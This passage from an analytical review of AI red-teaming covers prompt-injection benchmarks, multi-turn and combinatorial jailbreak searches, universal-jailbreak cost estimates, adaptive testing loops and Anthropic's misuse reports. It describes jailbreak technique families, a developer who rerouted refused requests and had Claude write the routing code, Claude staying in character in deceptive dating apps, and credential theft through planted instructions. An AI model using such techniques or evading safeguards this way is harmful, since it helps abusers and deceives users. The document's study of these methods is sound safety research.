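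In HarnessSafe, changing the harness affected how often attacks succeeded, but changing the model had a larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.96% in Codex and 16.93% in Claude Code, and its average score for stopping attacks fell from 62.3 to 39.4. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the only model they ran in more than one harness, but their results also include Kimi K3 in two, with nearly equal scores of 43.3 and 44.5. The Kimi K3 comparison is rough because one of the harnesses couldn't run some of the cases. Within Claude Code, ASRs ranged from 1.27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.26% for MiniMax M2.5.

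The harness effect was largest in Li and colleagues' tests, which included harnesses built for security. Planting attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 64.7% of cases in OpenClaw and 9.3% in SeClaw. However, the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks in SeClaw (39.3%, compared with 76.0% in OpenClaw), so SeClaw's low ASR may partly reflect a lower completion rate for tasks of any kind.

How much the harness matters thus depends on which harnesses a study includes and how it sets them up. Li and colleagues used each harness's default settings. Zhang and colleagues chose the most permissive mode that runs without human confirmation, and Zhou and colleagues automated the responses to permission prompts. These last two choices could remove some of the protection a harness provides by having a person approve risky actions, and so make harnesses look more alike than they are in use.

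A benchmark centred on one harness can't detect these differences. Zhou and colleagues say this applies to the main evaluation of *AgentCanary* (2026), which mostly uses OpenClaw. AgentCanary pairs five categories of risk entry with seven categories of impact, and separately scores whether the outcome was safe, whether the agent showed awareness of the threat and whether it did its task. One entry category covers failures that arise without an attacker, which the other benchmarks' carrier labels leave out.

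Even a harness with strong protection may not protect every model. In ZeroClaw, planting attacks succeeded in 11.3% of cases with GPT-5.4, 12.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in 63.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The benchmark probably exaggerates this gap, because it includes only attacks that had already worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro at least once.

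## Multi-turn, adaptive and large-scale search tests

A benchmark with fixed cases measures how often a system fails on those cases. A tester can instead search for failures, by continuing after a refusal, adjusting each attempt to the last answer, or trying thousands of combinations of known techniques. The result then depends on how long and how skilfully the tester searches. If each attempt independently has probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

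$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=2\%$, the chance of at least one success is 2% after one attempt, 18% after ten and 87% after a hundred, although the system hasn't changed. The first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, or 50 here, so the number of attempts a search needs can itself serve as a measure of safety.

A success rate from a search therefore means little unless the search effort is also stated. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for developers, launched a public tracker in December that includes indirect prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 17% for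 the Nvidia model. Real attacks vary too much for this conversion to be reliable, but it shows why comparing a 15-attack rate with a single-attack rate from another benchmark would be misleading.

Searches also differ in whether they adapt. A conversation can follow a fixed script for several turns, and a program can try thousands of attacks without using the results of earlier ones to choose later ones.

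### Single-turn and multi-turn rates

In May 2026 Cisco, a networking and security vendor, published a comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from five companies. The researchers sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts, or 30,090 in all, and used 6,986 multi-turn prompts in 1,456 conversations. The table combines figures from Cisco's announcement and SC Media's coverage.

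| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Cisco doesn't say in its announcement that the single-turn and multi-turn attacks targeted the same harms, so the results don't show that extra turns made GPT-5.4 nine times as vulnerable. Cisco also analyses the two sets differently. It sorts single-turn failures by procedure and type of content, and multi-turn failures by strategy.

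The Nova results suggest that the sets do differ. An attacker with several turns can use the first for the best single-turn prompt, so extra turns shouldn't halve the success rate if the harms and scoring are the same. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice were prominent among the single-turn failures, and a model with a loose policy on swearing could score badly on the single-turn set but resist the multi-turn attacks. Nova Micro might also lose track of a long exchange. Either way, the two columns aren't matched, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of adding turns.

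Comparisons between models are sounder because Cisco used the same prompt sets for all of them. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and Nova 2 Lite had almost identical single-turn rates, but the highest and lowest multi-turn rates of the 15 models. If the conversations were split evenly, each model had about 97, and the uncertainty in its rate would be up to 10 points either way, far less than the 80-point difference between the two. A buyer could not have told from the single-turn scores which of them was safer in conversation.

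The study also includes one good matched comparison, which varies the reasoning setting rather than the number of turns. With the same prompts and harness, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn ASR from 88.3% to 43.5%. A result for Grok 4.1 Fast is therefore incomplete unless it states whether reasoning was on.

Cisco recommends that developers publish an ASR for each of five strategy families: role play, misdirection, reframing after a refusal, splitting a request into parts, and gradual escalation. Within each family, it notes, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 points apart. But the overall multi-turn rates were also 80 points apart, so we would expect a similar spread within each family even if strategy made no difference. Cisco's finding that even models with low overall rates varied meaningfully by strategy is a better argument. However, if conversations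 were split evenly, each model would have only about 19 per family, and one changed verdict would move a rate by five points.

Cisco has a commercial interest in these findings. It concludes that protection has to move outside the model, to guardrails and monitoring, and says the findings are meant to inform its own product, Cisco AI Defense. This interest makes independent replication desirable, though it doesn't justify dismissing the measurements.

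It is also unclear how adaptive the attacks were. Cisco says the test shows what happens when an attacker can adapt, but also says it used a fixed snapshot of its attack collection. If the later turns were written in advance, the study measured resistance to scripted conversations, and an attacker who adapted to the replies might succeed more often.

Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, found multi-turn success rates two to ten times the single-turn rates. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) made a better-controlled comparison using harms from HarmBench. People attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. This shows that a skilled, patient attacker can do much better than the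 automated tests suggested. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra turns, because the comparison also replaced automated attackers with humans. Broomfield and colleagues' test of the same content in one turn and in several is still the cleaner evidence that the number of turns can itself matter.

### Searching combinations of known techniques

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search that didn't adapt to the models' answers. They published it in July for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, along with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on the same attacks. They assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 are framings, such as a narrative or document, that can carry a harmful request on their own. Another 21 add pressure or context, such as a persona or false authority. Another 17 change the form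 of the content, for example by encoding or translating it, and the remaining 6 are scripted follow-up messages. There are over 100 million valid combinations.

The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red-teamer design another 500. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they did it in three stages:

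1. Each combination faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 and had to succeed on at least three quarters.

A combination that passed the last stage was a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. An attacker who finds one can reuse it to ask almost anything in the domain, whereas an attack that works once may have succeeded by luck. An average ASR does not measure this reusability. The totals below count a combination once for each model on which it was universal in one or more domains.

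| Model | Random search (1,000 tried) | Expert design (500 tried) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert pool was half the size of the random one. The expert's yield per combination tried was 12 times that of random search on Grok 4.5 and 26 times on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert didn't tailor the combinations to any model or watch the results, so the advantage comes from experience alone. These results come from one person, and another red-teamer might have done much better or worse.

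However, many of the 448 universal jailbreaks must overlap, because the expert repeatedly used techniques that had worked before, so they shouldn't be counted as separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues also found that the two searches ranked model-domain pairs similarly by weakness, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over ten pairs. They conclude that the expert attacked the same weak points more effectively rather than uncovering different ones.

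In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave says people are still better than hill-climbing search at recognising patterns that generalise. Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing an attack and keeping the changes that help. The leaderboard can't confirm his view because its automated search only drew combinations at random.

Random search was less effective at finding jailbreaks but better for measuring the effect of each technique. Because the program chose the added techniques independently, Timm and colleagues could compare combinations with and without a given technique and average over everything else. Few of the agent benchmarks allow this, since their cases differ in many ways at once. The expert's five most favoured techniques all raised the ASR, while five that the expert left out had little effect or lowered it.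 Some techniques raised the ASR across models and domains, while others raised it in some and lowered it in others. A test plan containing only techniques with these mixed effects could rank two models in either order, depending on which techniques it included.

### What zero means

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed often enough to show that the test can detect weak safeguards, so the zero scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that they resist common, publicly known attacks much better than those two models. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also scored zero.

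The search is much weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. When $n$ random attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about $3/n$. For 1,000 random combinations out of 100 million, that limit is about 0.3%, so the search can't rule out that as many as 300,000 combinations of the techniques it used would work. It also can't rule out attacks of other kinds. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that refine an attack against the live model, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. They also tested only chat, without tools.

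The scoring makes it even harder to find a universal jailbreak. Three automated evaluators had to agree that a reply was harmful and on topic. On 600 replies that people had labelled, they wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe ones and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. In biology they missed 33%. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the three-quarters threshold.

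The miss rate can't be that high for every attack, since ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But the search found no universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and those results are less reliable than a finding of zero would be in cyber, where the evaluators' miss rate was 11%. The miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown because the 200 labelled replies from them contained no successful jailbreaks.

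The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) broke two of the GPT models that scored zero. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security firm Penligent, summarises OpenAI's system card (its safety report on a model) for GPT-5.6 as saying that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it mitigated the ones AISI reported. These findings are compatible with the zero scores on the leaderboard, because AISI's experts could adapt their attacks, unlike FAR.AI's search.

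### The cost of a first failure

Even when every system eventually breaks, the time or money needed to break it can separate strong safeguards from weak ones. A red team that records only whether it eventually succeeded would miss these differences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk on AISI's work, Davies reported that testers had jailbroken every frontier system they tried. For some models, though, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The time also depended on the harm, with biological misuse taking 5 hours and other harmful content taking 10 minutes.

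Timm and colleagues estimate the cost in dollars. Their imagined attacker takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, and runs a full check of 103 attempts only on those that succeed on at least half. In simplified notation,

$$\text{cost} = c \times \left[8 + s\,(103-8)\right] \times \frac{N}{W} \times r$$

Here $c$ is the average price of one attempt, $s$ is the share of combinations that pass the quick screen, $N$ is the number of combinations, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both steps. The factor $r$ is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises as they become near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas.

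| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

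When the researchers varied their assumptions, the models stayed in the same order but the dollar amounts changed. For an attacker who skips the quick screen, the median cost rises from $164 to $925 on Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

FAR.AI's headline costs, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are simple averages: the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. By that measure cyber was Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, whereas in the table it is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok was jailbroken. Near-duplicates may be part of the reason, because the simple average counts each of them as a new find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, also claims that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested.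 But the technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain.

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound that is the same for every case where the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also much less than a developer can spend. OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost over $70,000 even at ten cents an hour.

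Cost to first failure also does not measure what the attacker gains. Timm and colleagues checked that replies were specific and relevant, but not that they were accurate or would make an attack easier. A draft framework from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would rate each jailbreak on the capability it adds, its scope, and how easy it is to discover and use. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, added capability matters most in the scheme, and a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero on it. The forum published the draft for comment in November 2026 and advises against relying on it yet.

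A leaderboard position also doesn't carry over to other harms and carriers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the second weakest of the four flagship models FAR.AI tested, but five months later two Gemini 4 models had the best results on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection test. The two rankings don't show whether Google improved its safeguards between the two generations or defends better against planted instructions than against users who want harm.

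### Letting earlier answers guide the search

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, describes a loop in which one language model, the Challenger, writes a test, the target responds, and a third model, the Judge, scores the response. The score influences what the loop tests next. In the experiments on chat models, each test is a single prompt, so the system adapts between tests but not within a conversation.

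CART labels every test on a matrix of 12 risks and 9 capabilities. The risks include prompt injection, jailbreaks, permission creep (an agent taking more access than it needs), hallucination and excessive refusal. The capabilities are the skills each test strains, such as following instructions, using tools within their limits, or staying safe across languages. Prompt injection, for example, can exploit poor control of tools or weak handling of an unusual language. The third dimension is a set of 12 strategy families, which range from authority and urgency to planting false assumptions over several rounds.

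After a first pass over the risks, CART mostly chooses the next one by Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing effort between exploring and exploiting. For each risk $r$, with $f_r$ failures in $n_r$ tests, it draws a random number

$$\theta_r \sim \mathrm{Beta}(f_r+1,\; n_r-f_r+1)$$

and tests the risk with the highest draw. A risk with six failures in ten tests gets an average draw of 0.58. One with no failures in a single test gets 0.33, so it still has a fair chance, but after twenty tests without a failure its average falls to 0.05. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered every risk and found nothing. Of the remaining 87, CART spent 58 on the two risks that looked weakest.

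This is an efficient way to find failures, but the resulting failure rate depends on the search. Zhang and colleagues say their rates don't estimate how often failures occur in deployment. Their best demonstration of the search's effect comes from 49 runs against one target, Kimi K2.6, using every pairing of seven models as Challenger and Judge. The table shows nine of those runs, plus the rate when the researchers replayed the stored prompts.

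| Challenger | Judge: Claude Opus 4.8 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.3% | 9.7% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% | 22.0% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7% | 77.0% | 51.0% |
| None (stored prompts replayed) | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

With Gemini as the Judge, Kimi K2.6 failed 9.7% of the tests written by Claude and 77.0% of those written by GPT-5.5. Across all 49 runs, the choice of Challenger, the model that writes the tests, accounted for about 74% of the variation, and the choice of Judge accounted for under 6%. The 77% failure rate therefore reflects GPT-5.5's test writing at least as much as Kimi's behavior.

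The choice of Judge matters even when the Challenger is strong. In the GPT-5.5 row, the rate ranges from 27.7% to 77.0%, and a lenient or mistaken Judge could steer the search towards cases it misjudges. Six other models agreed with 98.9% of the 282 verdicts they checked, but those verdicts came from a run in which Kimi played all three roles and had a 17.5% failure rate. Having several Judges rescore the transcripts from the 77% run would show how many of its failures they confirm.

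In the main experiments, which used Claude as Challenger and Gemini as Judge, adaptive testing found more failures than replay for every target with a baseline. The gap was largest for agents, where replay found almost none. A low score on fixed prompts can therefore hide many weaknesses, but these results don't show that adaptation caused the difference. The replay condition had no Challenger, so it lacked both new wording and feedback. A third condition, in which the Challenger rewrites prompts without seeing any results, would separate the effect of new wording from that of feedback. FAR.AI's expert achieved a high yield without feedback, so skilled prompt writing could account for much of CART's gain.

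CART can also find different harms from those it starts with. When it started from benchmarks of harmful requests, failure rates were high for excessive refusal, hallucination and claims about the model's own identity, and among the lowest for jailbreaks. A model can therefore pass a replayed weapons question and later fail in a different way, by inventing a fact about its training. Some results showed less risk under CART than under replay. Kimi's average risk score for following instructions was 0.52 out of 5 under replay and 0.17 under CART, perhaps because CART had shifted to testing other weaknesses.

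An adaptive search can leave gaps that a fixed grid would not. CART's first pass tests every risk at least once but may miss some of the 108 combinations of risk and capability. On the harmful-request benchmarks, with a limit of 1,000 rounds, it produced no result for Claude's ability to correct its own mistakes.

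## Evidence from red teams at work and from real misuse

CART's labels at least make its gaps easy to find, but people who red-team by hand often leave no such record. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, including hobbyists, security researchers and members of professional red teams. Most had no organised way of tracking their prompts or the models' answers, though many thought they should have one. Without such records, nobody can work out afterwards what a team covered.

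### What red-teamers try

The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Inie and colleagues sorted the approaches the interviewees described into 12 strategies and 35 narrower techniques.

| Category | Strategies | Some of the techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Language | code and encoding, prompt injection, stylised wording | Base64, formal language |
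| Rhetoric | persuasion and manipulation, Socratic questioning | distraction, gradual escalation |
| Possible worlds | emulation, world building | an imaginary computer, invented scenarios |
| Fictionalising | switching genres, re-storying, role play | poetry, games, forum posts, claimed authority |
| Stratagems | scattershot, meta-prompting | regenerating the answer, asking the model for examples |

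This scheme mixes carriers, such as poetry and Base64, with elicitation strategies, such as escalation and claimed authority. It also includes regenerating an answer, which is neither because it only repeats the attempt. A team could therefore use a dozen of these techniques and still test only one or two carriers. Nearly all 35 techniques involve text that a user types into a chat, and the genres are poetry, games and forum posts. None uses a workplace document, such as a report or a funding application.

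The participants' goals may explain this. Most were curious or having fun, and some described games with agreed targets, such as getting a drug recipe, advice on tax evasion or instructions for raising the dead. Outside the professional teams, most people estimated spending between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Someone who wants a striking result within a few hours has little reason to pose as a scientist with a grant deadline.

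One participant described something close to a grid, with 10 or 20 adversarial approaches on one axis and attributes such as race, gender and age on the other, used to see which intersections made the model fail. Inie and colleagues don't report how many others worked this way. They recruited people who were active in online discussions and then asked them to suggest others, so the participants came from a community whose members borrowed each other's ideas. The taxonomy is good evidence of what early chat red-teamers knew how to do, but it doesn't show how often they used each approach or what teams that test agents do now.

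Who is on the team also seems to affect which risks get tested. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared public accounts of six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and early Claude models. Crowdworkers had little time and tended to return to areas where harmful output was easy to get, so risks that took more work could go untested. Subject experts usually had more time, sometimes had access to models without safeguards, and explored different risks in more depth. When language models did the red-teaming, the classifiers that scored the replies were built from existing datasets and detected only certain kinds of offensive reply. Some organisations ran one round, while others used early results to decide what to examine next.

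Six public accounts can't show which of these differences caused the others. The experts had more time and better access as well as more knowledge, and a crowdworker given two weeks might have explored further. Only half of the exercises published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they found, although one released all 38,961 of its attacks.

### How instructions steer the results

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied experimentally how instructions influence red-teaming. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. Some told red-teamers little more than to make the AI behave badly. Others named a risk, defined it, gave worked examples and set rules about what not to do.

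The experiment used five instruction texts from exercises that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AISI ran with human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next specified loss of life, and the narrowest asked for instructions for making a particular poison. One small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them automatically against five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. A judge model scored the replies, and the table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

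| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Narrower | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Broad instructions did best overall, but narrowing the instructions also changes the harm, so the comparisons aren't matched. An attacker told to elicit physical harm can settle for something mild, whereas one told to get a poison recipe can't. Broad instructions may therefore have done better because attackers drifted towards easy targets, as the 2024 review found crowdworkers doing.

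Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm, such as a poison, triggers refusals, but this explanation is uncertain. For GLM-5.2, one of the five targets, the ASR for physical harm was 13.9% with broad instructions, 5.1% when they specified loss of life and 5.3% when they named the poison, so the whole drop came before the poison was named. Each kind of harm also has only one example at the narrowest level, so the rise to 22.7% for psychological harm may mean only that the chosen example was easy to elicit.

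Attack success also varied with the style of the instructions. The ASR was 21.7% for instructions with examples and 14.4% for those without, but 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without. Short and long instructions had higher ASRs than medium ones. This evidence is only correlational, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge, because the examples and definitions were already in the original texts. Judging from the overall averages, about two of the five texts had examples and about two had definitions. With so few texts, almost any other difference between them could be responsible. Adding examples to a text that lacks them, and changing nothing else, would be a much better test.

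Feffer and colleagues also compare how much the instructions and the target model affect success. A typical change in the harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. Starting from a 17% success rate, these changes would raise it to about 20% and 21%, respectively. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model, but this depends on which models they chose. Their five targets differed only modestly in resistance, whereas FAR.AI's search found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5. With two such models among the targets, the choice of model would matter far more than the instructions.

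The patterns held when an unnamed proprietary model replaced GLM-4.7-Flash as the attacker, and also when the proprietary model was a target. However, no people took part, and a model may imitate the examples on an instruction sheet when an experienced person would ignore them and try something else. Another limitation is that the main results are attack success rates, and two sets of instructions could have the same rate while producing attacks in entirely different cells.

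Readers need a red team's instructions, or at least a description of them, to know which harms the team was looking for, and publishing them takes little effort. Feffer and colleagues go further and call an ASR reported without its instructions "uninterpretable", which is too strong when the instructions change the ASR by only a few percentage points.

### Harmful work in ordinary documents

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In May 2026, the company's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a research funding application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The aim was to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better.

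The carrier was therefore a professional document of a kind that scientists routinely write. Anthropic describes no persona, threat or false permission in the request. The research could have helped to develop vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus. Anthropic was worried partly because the applicants, who appeared to be civilians, planned to do the work at a military research institute.

The project kept using Claude after the block. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic offers no service access to AI models. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer was back within days and went on to route biology prompts away from Claude altogether. Claude wrote much of the routing code, which the developer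 presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research, which now emphasised the functions the virus lost rather than those it gained.

Parts of the same project reached Claude as a grant application, a programming task and a text to edit, and Anthropic reports blocking only the grant application. This isn't a matched comparison either, because editing a finished text helps less than planning an experiment, and routing code contains no biology. Still, it shows that a harmful project can change carriers even when nobody is testing them. Anthropic concludes from its cases that its classifiers robustly guard the content they were designed to restrict, which is hard to reconcile with the editing unless the edited texts left out the restricted details.

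Another grant application had the opposite result. It proposed research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. Anthropic says its classifiers allowed the work because it was dual-use and focused on weakening the virus, but that the same knowledge could also help someone strengthen one. A red team that tried only one of these applications would have drawn the wrong conclusion about grant applications.

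The right answer is also unclear. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, so a scorer can't simply count the drafted application as a successful attack. In a story carried by WHDH, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said it was uncomfortable for companies to make such value judgements for society without democratic oversight. A red team has to decide before the test which assistance counts as harmful, and experts may disagree.

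In a case involving bird flu, a researcher switched to weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because of the classifiers. This fits Jordan's finding that no input classifier blocked any benchmark prompt to Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help, but a team that tested only the company's strongest model would have missed this route.

The carriers and strategies in other kinds of misuse were just as varied.

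| Operation | How the work reached Claude | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and malware aimed at Iranians | openly malicious requests, then small web-development tasks spread over several sessions | Claude refused nine in ten of the open requests, but safeguards were less consistent on the fragments |
| Surveillance for Iranian security agencies | requests to profile people, and software engineering tasks | Claude refused explicit profiling but accepted many of the engineering tasks |
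| Russian influence campaign in the Central African Republic | rules for scoring radio staff, with a political weighting | Claude flagged the weighting, and the operator gave it a neutral label and kept it |
| Deceptive dating apps | a system prompt that resembled ordinary companion role play | Claude stayed in character in effectively all sampled exchanges |

Some of this falls in cells that red teams already explore. Inie and colleagues' participants used role play and reworded requests, and Cisco's strategy families include reframing after a refusal and splitting a request into parts. But in the phishing case the parts arrived in separate sessions, so a test confined to one conversation would have missed the pattern. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments, so the size of the drop in refusals is unknown. Each fragment was harmless on its own, and refusing them all would also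 block honest developers who make similar requests.

In the dating apps, the company that deployed Claude wanted the harm and the users were its victims, whereas in the usual cases a user wants the harm or a stranger plants instructions. The users believed they were talking to people, and nothing in any single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it. In a few sampled exchanges, Claude did identify the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but it still replied in character. This resembles the gap between recognising harm and refusing that Zhao and colleagues found in small models, though a written chain of reasoning is weaker evidence than their interventions.

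Two other cases look much more like published tests. In the first, a Russian-speaking group planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system and got it to hand over its credentials, then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. Agent benchmarks commonly test whether planted content can make an agent leak credentials. In the second, an AI lab that Anthropic doesn't name sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for exposing its hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. This lab closely resembles the attacker whose costs Timm and colleagues estimated.

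### Misuse that never becomes public

Anthropic says that its cases aren't typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A case therefore has to pass two filters before outsiders learn of it, because the developer must detect the misuse and then choose to publish it. If $p_k$ is the share of all misuse that uses carrier $k$, $d_k$ the chance of detection and $s_k$ the chance that the developer publishes a detected case, the carrier's share of published cases is

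$$\frac{p_k\,d_k\,s_k}{\sum_j p_j\,d_j\,s_j}$$

Counting published cases can't show which carriers attackers use most, because outsiders don't know the developer's detection and publication rates for each carrier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all misuse is openly malicious and half arrives in ordinary documents, and that the developer detects 80% of the first half and 10% of the second. Ordinary documents would then make up only 11% of detected cases. If the developer were eight times as likely to publish those cases, because they are more surprising, their share of published cases would return to 50%.

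The cases also lack the totals needed to calculate a success rate for each cell. Anthropic reports that it blocked one grant application and drafted another, but not how many similar requests it received or how many legitimate applications its classifiers stopped. A single case can still show that a cell occurs in real misuse and so belongs in a test plan.

Anthropic has also studied a larger group, 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is broader than a handful of striking cases, but it still includes only people the company caught. For the biology part of the threat report, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. A developer that starts from institutions instead of blocked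 requests can find work that its classifiers never flagged, although it would still miss users who hid where they worked. If Anthropic also published how many of the requests in such a review its classifiers had stopped, outsiders could begin to estimate how often the classifiers fail.

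## What test results can and cannot show statistically

Unlike published misuse cases, a red team's own logs can give a success rate for every cell it tested. The easiest way to misinterpret these rates is to average them. For example, a plan with five harms, six carriers and six strategies has 180 cells. If the team runs each cell equally often, and the system always fails in one cell and never in the others, an attacker who finds the weak cell will succeed every time, but the overall attack success rate (ASR) will be only 1/180, or 0.56%.

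### What a clean cell shows

Reporting each cell separately solves this problem but leaves few runs per cell. If the system fails with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

Twenty clean runs give a 95% upper confidence bound of 13.9% on the failure rate. This bound is loose, since a cell that fails one run in ten will still pass twenty in a row about 12% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean runs. AgentS4D runs each case only once on each harness-model pair, so a clean result there gives a bound of 95%.

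Testing many cells creates another difficulty. If all 180 cells had a true failure rate of 13.9%, about nine would get through 20 runs without a failure by luck, and the team would wrongly conclude that those nine were safer. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% allowance among the cells:

$$1-\left(\frac{0.05}{180}\right)^{1/20} \approx 34\%$$

With 20 clean runs in each of 180 cells, the corrected upper bound on the failure rate that holds for all cells at once is about 34%. Lowering it to 1% would take 815 clean runs per cell, or nearly 147,000 in total.

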